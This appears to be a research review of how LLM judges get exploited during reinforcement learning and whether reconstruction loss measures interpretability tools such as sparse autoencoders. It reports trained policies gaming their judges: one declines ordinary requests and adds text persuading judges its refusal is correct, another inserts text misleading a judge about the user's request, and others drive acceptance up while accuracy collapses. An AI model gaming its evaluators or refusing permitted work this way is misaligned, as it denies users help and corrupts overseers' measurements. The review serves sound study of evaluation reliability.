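Judges can also reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, a Llama model declined to answer 98 percent of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94 percent of them, so training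 had not erased the knowledge.

A majority vote of five judges did no better, and the two models they trained lost 85 and 95 percent of these answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because a model trained with equally strict but random rejections refused about as many questions without concentrating its refusals in one category.

### A held-out judge that failed

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the gold-scorer design from reward-model research to LLM judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded a large set of answers, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its grades. Some small judges gave a grade immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do partly by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.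 Liu and colleagues then trained policies with the small judges' grades as the reward and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of the earlier reward-model experiments. Most policies eventually got the highest possible grade from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

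Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving under the gold judge, the experiment's measure of success, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct.

The small judges may share weaknesses with the gold judge, which had supplied their grades and reasoning. The same policy also did well with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers with a baseline's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1. Another policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on a set of hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. That policy's answers included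 text that misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for.

GPT-4.1 was a held-out judge by the usual standard, since it had no part in the training and judged different prompts, but it failed as a check. It may have been less independent than it looks, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge. Liu and colleagues did not report whether a judge from another company would have done better. Policies based on two other models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

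The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict how policies trained with them would turn out. One non-reasoning judge, which received grading criteria written by the gold judge, scored 89.7 out of 100 on agreement, but it produced policies whose gold scores collapsed. A reasoning judge scored 89.3 and produced policies whose gold scores rose sharply, though not because their answers were better.

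### Judges that favor their relatives

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model then judges the small one, it may reward its own style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied three relationships between the model that writes the training data and the judge: they are the same model, one learned from the other, or they belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

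GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a student model was trained on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another. To separate bias from quality, the leakage score compares the win rates that two judges gave the same student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 62 percent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the same student 38 percent. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 24 percent above it. The same calculation is done for Gemini's student, using Gemini's figure, and the leakage score is the mean of the two percentages.

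For GPT-4o and Gemini with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student, the scores averaged over two benchmarks were:

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

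The pair of GPT-4o and LLaMA was an exception, with scores close to zero (−0.1 and 1.7 percent) even though each model judged its own student. However, Li and colleagues' measure detects only differences between two judges. If both models favored the same style, they could overrate both students and still produce a score of zero.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier told three students apart with 82 percent accuracy. Training a student on a model's preferences between pairs of answers produced a leakage score of 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for training it to imitate the model's answers.

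Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias, using comparisons that people had labeled. They measured how much more often a judge wrongly favored a related model than wrongly favored its opponent. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the instructions did not help.

A judge can favor answers from its own model family even when no one has trained a model on its verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared the support that each family's answers received from that family's judge with the support they received from the other judges. Qwen's answers, for instance, got 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the rest. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families and did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human judgements of quality.

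After correction for answer quality, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Without that correction, Qwen looks heavily biased because its answers were good, while Yi looks unbiased because its answers were weak. In a snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an LLM judge, neighboring models were typically about 1 point apart, so a 7.6-point advantage could easily change their order.

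### Which judges are easiest to exploit

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether a judge stays reliable as long as it is much more capable than the policy. The experiments used small policies, grade-school math and 12 policy-judge pairs. None of the judges saw the correct answers or changed during training. Wang measured their initial skill by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing.

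Seven judges trained the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters and started with an accuracy of 0.33:

| Judge | Initial AUROC | Share accepted, before and after | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 |
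| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy never improved. The OLMo-2 1B judge accepted every answer from the policy, which got only 2 percent of the problems right.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers. It raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The judges therefore probably caused the collapses in the table, but they probably didn't cause the smaller policy's failure to improve.

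To compare judges, Wang calculated how far each false-positive rate had moved from its starting value toward 100 percent. The rate moved less for judges that were better initially, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). It also moved less for the larger judge within each family. Size was a poor predictor across families, because among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters the rate moved 37 percent of the distance for Qwen, 67 percent for Llama and 85 percent for OLMo-2.

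The results on speed did not fit the idea that a capability gap protects the judge. In one comparison planned in advance, the pair with the larger gap reached the exploitation threshold 3.5 times sooner. Wang acknowledges that twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's own skill. Wang also found less transfer between model families than Zhou did. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled larger Qwen judges transferred partially.

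Wang looked for a way to predict how exploitable a judge is before a team spends money on training, and screened eight possible predictors on the first eight combinations. The best was the slope relating a judge's score to the chance that an answer is right. Its rank correlation with the final depth of exploitation was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUROC. Wang then committed in writing to this predictor and its formula before training against three new judges.

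On the new judges, the slope's predictions were off by 0.188 on average and AUROC's by 0.095. AUROC put all three judges in the right order and the slope got one pair wrong, but with three judges a random order would be right one time in six. The test was inconclusive, as Wang reports, but it removed most of the reason to prefer the slope. The slope's earlier lead may have come partly from its being picked as the best of eight candidates on only eight cases.

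### Checking a judge against people

People can check a judge by grading some of the same answers, but the check has to test the task the judge is used for. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The grades correlated at 0.47 with reference scores, which many teams would find acceptable. But using them to pick the best of the four answers achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

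Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same grade in about two-thirds of pairs. On a separate set of pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent. The original grades might be good enough to compare models over thousands of prompts, but much reinforcement learning depends on ranking answers to the same prompt.

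Agreement between judges cannot replace human labels. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two LLM judges agreed in 93.6 percent of runs on whether an AI agent had exploited a shortcut planted in its task. People labeled 23 of the cases where the judges agreed, and reached the same verdict in 18. Most of the cases sent to people were chosen for being hard, so this result is not an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy. Human labels also need to cover more than the examples used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge's agreement with people was 80 percent on a small tuning set and 51.9 percent on the full set.

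Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran a more convincing check in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 chat models on simulated conversations in which some users reward bad advice, such as encouragement to start smoking. A Llama model played the users and supplied the reward, while a separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how harmful the responses were. The three researchers then rated 150 responses themselves without knowing the model, the stage of training or the judge's score.

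The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Comparing each researcher with the average of the other two gave 0.807. Replacing that researcher with the judge gave 0.786, so the judge agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with one another. They had chosen responses with a wide range of scores, which makes agreement easier, but it did so for the researchers as well as the judge.

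The responses came from the models in training, so the check covered the kinds of output that the reward had encouraged. The judge was more lenient than the researchers in two of the three settings, so Eshuijs and colleagues use it to track changes in harmfulness during training, not to measure how harmful a response is in absolute terms. They had no human ratings to compare with those of the Llama model that supplied the reward. They compared it only with a second language model, and the two agreed poorly, so it is unclear whether real users would have rewarded the same advice.

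## Reconstruction loss in sparse autoencoders

Reward models and LLM judges score the text a model produces. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model while it produces that text, where nobody can collect human preferences or write an answer key. At each layer, the model turns every token into an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers. Single numbers in that list are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few directions are in use at a time.

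Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find these directions. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) cites a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in one of its models. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model worked the bridge into its answers. If every feature matched one meaningful concept, researchers could read an activation as a short list of concepts, and perhaps notice when a model was planning to deceive them.

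### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, and a decoder, which adds the features back together. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the standard form, which amounts to

- encoder: h = ReLU(Ax + a)
- decoder: x̂ = Dh + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h has one entry for each feature, giving its strength, and each column of the matrix D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to lower

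loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in h).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's copy of it. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes most feature strengths to zero. Some newer designs replace the second term with a limit. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the K strongest features for each token. In a typical setup for a small language model, the activation has 2,304 numbers and the SAE has 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active on any one token.

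Papers often report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. FVE is 0 if the SAE does no better than that guess and 1 if it reconstructs the activations perfectly. The loss does not measure whether features match concepts. Researchers hope that an SAE that must reconstruct activations from only a few features will learn the model's own concepts, because those should describe the activations with the fewest features.

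### A wrong dictionary that reconstructs perfectly

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. The first is 1 when the text is about a mammal, and the second is 1 when it is about a pig, so a cow gives (1, 0) and a pig gives (1, 1). The right dictionary has a mammal direction, (1, 0), and a pig direction, (0, 1). A wrong dictionary has (1, 0) for mammals other than pigs and a diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), for pigs.

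Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly and have the same penalty for cows. For a pig, the right dictionary needs two features at strength 1, a penalty of 2λ. The wrong one needs only the diagonal at strength 1.41, a penalty of 1.41λ, so it has the lower loss. An encoder can easily produce it by subtracting the second number from the first to get the strength of the "mammal" feature. Anyone who uses that feature to find texts about mammals will miss all the ones about pigs.

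Karvonen and colleagues call this problem feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 percent of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Testing on new data would not expose the error, because the wrong dictionary reconstructs new activations as well as the right one would. In the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features could store a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but its features would not explain anything.

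### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features when those features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, so every SAE had the correct size and sparsity.

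In one version of the test, all the planted features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached a respectable FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of these features. For only 3 of the 3,200 features did BatchTopK learn a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the planted one (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the planted features, so the activations contained enough information to find them.

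In the other version, some planted features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models. All four architectures had an FVE of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the planted features, while the other three each recovered 7 to 9 percent.

The SAEs mainly found the most common features, because the loss measures average error and missing a rare feature adds almost nothing to it. The most common planted features appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. At these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all appearances, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature. A rare feature could still matter a great deal if it represented an intention to deceive.

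The planted features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder, but the 7 to 9 percent figure is not an estimate for SAEs trained on real language models.

### Baselines that are partly random

Nobody knows the right features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to null baselines. They trained ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three versions that had a random component:

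- Frozen decoder: every feature has a random direction that never changes, and training adjusts only when and how strongly the feature is active.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which texts activate each feature, and training adjusts only the threshold for activation and the feature's direction.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but after each training step the procedure pulls back any that has drifted below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.

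They compared these on FVE and on three other common measures. In automated interpretability, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of them do. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps features between words to test whether this can, for example, change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

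| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still move each feature of the soft-frozen SAE substantially toward a useful direction. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The table therefore shows that these measures barely distinguish precise directions from rough ones, but not that trained SAEs are no better than random.

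The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. Their FVE was 0.58 and 0.60, and their causal-editing scores were around 0.6. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 percent of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. But on sparse probing, at a slightly different sparsity, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features some will match a given concept by chance. Here the training objective was the better measure, since FVE clearly separated fixed random directions from learned ones and sparse probing did not.

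Automated interpretability failed a different null test, which randomized the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

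A random model has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the most recent token. Its features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe and predict. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The descriptions of the random model's features may well have been accurate. The score measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active, so a feature for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract idea.

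Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each occurrence of a token with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to near chance. A team that ran only this control would have concluded that the measure worked.

Averaging interpretability scores over features can also hide a few meaningless features that matter to the reconstruction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a hypothetical SAE in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a small group of meaningless features does the rest of the reconstruction. Its average interpretability would be excellent. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active, so that the meaningless ones count for more.

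### Replacing reconstruction with a set of tests

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most work on SAEs still measured progress by reconstruction at a given sparsity. They tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including the three above. These measures often ranked the SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small general dictionary nested inside larger ones, reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but did better on absorption and on keeping concepts separate. Enlarging the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but made absorption worse.

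Two of the measures were new. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several categories, removes the features most important to one category, and checks whether that category's classifier loses more accuracy than the others.

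In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures, including one added after publication. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores was noise.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
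| Causal editing (combined score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap needed for 95 percent confidence that two SAEs differ when each has one score, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation. Sae-probes, added later, is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. Korznikov and colleagues' trained and soft-frozen SAEs differ by 0.03 in both sparse probing and automated interpretability. As a rough guide, the sparse probing gap would be too small to detect from single runs, but the automated interpretability gap would probably be real.

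For the second check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 planted features, some arranged in hierarchies like mammal and pig, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores followed this measure fairly well on tasks that combined several planted features, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. They were less useful on simple tasks, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 despite large differences in how well the SAEs matched the true directions.

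TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of −0.03 with the truth. SCR correlated at 0.65 when it removed 10 features and at −0.64 when it removed 500. Even with 10 features removed, SCR scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin built from the planted features. Automated interpretability and causal editing could not be checked this way because they need real text or a real language model.

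Chanin's third check followed SAEs through training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Counting this against the metrics assumes that training improves an SAE, but training lowers the loss, and the planted tests show that an SAE with a low loss can still have a poor dictionary. More training could in principle make absorption worse. Still, it is hard to believe that an SAE is best before it has learned anything, and SCR also did badly in the planted test, which doesn't rely on that assumption.

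No other measure separated the SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error. Chanin also trained four closely related Matryoshka SAE designs three times each, to imitate the small comparisons researchers make when improving a design. The differences between designs clearly exceeded the noise on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those were reconstruction measures, two came from sae-probes and one came from causal editing. On many of the other scores, a different design did best in each of the three repeats.

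### Precise or relevant

Reconstruction error clearly ranks two similar SAEs, but SAEs that explain the same fraction of variance can differ fivefold in how many planted features they recover. Most of the substitute metrics measure something closer to what researchers care about, but are too noisy to detect small improvements.

The clean separation in Chanin's comparison of very different SAEs is less impressive than it looks, because some of it reflects a setting that Chanin chose. Two of the SAEs had 50 active features per token and two had 100, which a researcher could find out without a benchmark, and an SAE that can use more features will usually reconstruct better.

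Noise is the easier problem to fix because repeated measurements average it out. Given the standard deviation in the table, about eight runs per SAE would reduce the smallest reliable difference for sparse probing from 0.035 to 0.01. More runs would not enable reconstruction error to detect an omission such as the missing pig.

Averaging out variation between training runs takes more compute, because each repeat requires training a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each one. Improving the tests may take less compute. Chanin credits the reliability of sae-probes largely to its many datasets and more careful classifier fitting.

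### SAEs against simple supervised methods

The datasets behind sae-probes come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which argued that if SAEs really find a model's concepts, they should help with some task that researchers already care about. The study chose probing, which means training a simple classifier on activations to detect a property of the text. Its 113 tasks included recognizing front-page headlines and telling whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, it compared classifiers that used SAE features with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression, that used the raw activations.

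With many SAEs to choose from, one could easily score well by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues picked a method for each task by its validation score and only then looked at its test score. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance.

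The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might prevent a classifier from learning quirks of the data. But adding SAEs did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, validation scores would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases.

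In 2025, Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on a safety task, detecting users with harmful intent. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. A linear classifier on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could, and they worked on similar new requests, but did worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

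Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was not a fair test of SAEs. Marks expected that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed activations into understandable concepts might not give classifiers that generalize better. In Marks's view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that this result was only one of many disappointing ones that had changed the team's mind.

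Marks's objection applies to classifiers restricted to a few features. Smith and colleagues also trained unrestricted linear classifiers on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did worse than classifiers trained on the original activations. The difference was only 0.002 on similar requests but 0.048 on the new ones, so the SAE had lost information that mattered more when the data changed. Reconstruction loss, averaged over all activations, barely reflects such an omission, because the missing information can be a tiny share of the total variance.

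After these results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority and advised others to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. Later that year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move toward measuring progress on concrete tasks. These tasks are proxies too, but researchers can use them to compare an SAE with a simple method and see whether the SAE adds anything.

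### Looking for concepts nobody specified

Probing starts with a concept the researcher has already named. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weakest at this task, because anyone with labeled examples can train a classifier directly, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

In one study they describe, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or simply prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

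Features found this way don't have to be accurate. Once a researcher has a hypothesis about headlines, people or a language model can label the headlines for that concept, and the researcher can test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses some examples might cause the researcher to overlook an idea, but the later test should catch a false hypothesis. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues similarly noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They realized that only the harmless set contained questions and corrected the data, which presumably also helped the linear classifier that later beat the SAEs.

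This defence is convincing, but it doesn't support using reconstruction loss to measure quality. It works because researchers check the ideas by other means, so a rough dictionary may be good enough. The headline study did not compare its SAE with a partly random one like Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, so it is unclear how much the precise directions contributed. Researchers can also sometimes make the same discoveries with simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary classifiers to find flaws in datasets, and Marks reports that semantic search did well in a model-auditing exercise.

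### A test with human labels

If people have labeled the concepts in a set of examples, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has features for them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers used photographs of birds with labels for details such as the pattern on the breast, and everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. For each label, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the images with that label. Their matching score measures how well the features and labels agree.

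A match could still be a coincidence, for instance if a feature responds to water and the labeled birds usually swim. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as whether a bird's breast was plain or spotted, and discarded failed edits. Their second score measures whether the matched features switch on when the detail appears and off when it disappears.

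The matching score was clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and the score based on edited images fell almost to zero. Three older measures were less reliable. One hardly changed, another showed the difference on everyday scenes but not on birds, and the third gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

The two new scores did not always agree. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to about 2,000 features, but the score on edited images peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches were apparently coincidences. An untrained SAE also matches more labels as its dictionary grows, so Klotz and colleagues subtract its score before comparing sizes.

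These scores are better evidence than FVE because the labels and edited pictures played no part in training the SAEs. But they cover only concepts that someone has labeled, so they don't measure how well an SAE finds unexpected ones. The dictionaries were also small (at most 4,096 features), and an untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat. Klotz and colleagues did not report results for a soft-frozen SAE, the baseline that nearly matched trained SAEs on language models.

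## Text explanations trained to reconstruct a model's internal state

After training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers still have to work out what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which skips this step by having a language model describe each activation in English. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, and its developers report the same score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They also ran many checks that did not rely on FVE, and these are a much better guide to when to believe an explanation.

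### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of a language model. The target is the model under study, and training never changes it. The verbalizer receives one of the target's activations, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. It does not see the text that the target was reading. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and turns it back into an activation. If h is the original activation, z the explanation and ĥ(z) the reconstructor's output, training lowers

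loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

As with SAEs, FVE compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation.

An ordinary language model has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from Claude's answer. This warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

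Reinforcement learning then trained the verbalizer to write explanations with low reconstruction error, using a KL penalty to limit drift, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new explanations. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cow" whenever the target is reading about pigs, and "pig" whenever it is reading about cows. The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns to decode the swapped words, so the loss is as low as if every word were right. The text doesn't have to make sense either. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE went up.

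Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, and that reconstruction tests only whether the information is there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the reconstruction objective does not guarantee faithful explanations, but argue that the explanations turn out to be informative anyway.

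### Checking explanations against the text

Researchers can predict part of what some activations encode. For instance, if a user's messages hint at an occupation, the activation probably encodes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five such tests and ran them throughout training on NLAs for three Claude models. Scores improved on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

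These gains are good evidence that training made the explanations more informative. But as the paper points out, a language model that only read the input would also do well on these tests, so the results don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text. FVE was also a poor way to compare models, since the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests.

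The researchers looked for private codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French, then giving them back to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports similar results with a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstructed activation 2.1 percent as far as substituting another conversation's explanation did. About one paraphrase in 20 moved it more than 25 percent as far, for no reason a reader could see.

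So the reconstructor mostly responds to the ordinary meaning of the words. Paraphrasing would not expose the swap of pigs and cows, though, because a reconstructor that misreads "pig" would probably misread "hog" in the same way. That requires a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried this with small models and artificial texts whose facts were all known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wordings that the reconstruction depended on. With an independent reconstructor, the reconstruction largely stopped depending on false wordings but still depended on true claims.

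Larger NLAs seem to rely less on such habits. Denamganaï cites an experiment with public NLAs in which one model's reconstructor could still use explanations written for another model. The switch reduced reconstruction quality by the equivalent of 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, so part of that gain may be specific to the original pairing of explanations and reconstructor.

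The explanations also generally agreed with the features that SAEs found in the same activations. This agreement supports the explanations' broad themes more than their details, because an SAE feature is usually less specific than a sentence. The check is also not fully independent, because SAEs are trained on reconstruction too.

In the most direct test of accuracy, Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 explanations into separate claims about the input text and checked each against it. About 64 percent of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28 percent of those naming a person or other entity and 24 percent of those giving a detail. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

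Training raised FVE, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those were more often true. They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for fact-checking.

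### Editing an explanation to change behavior
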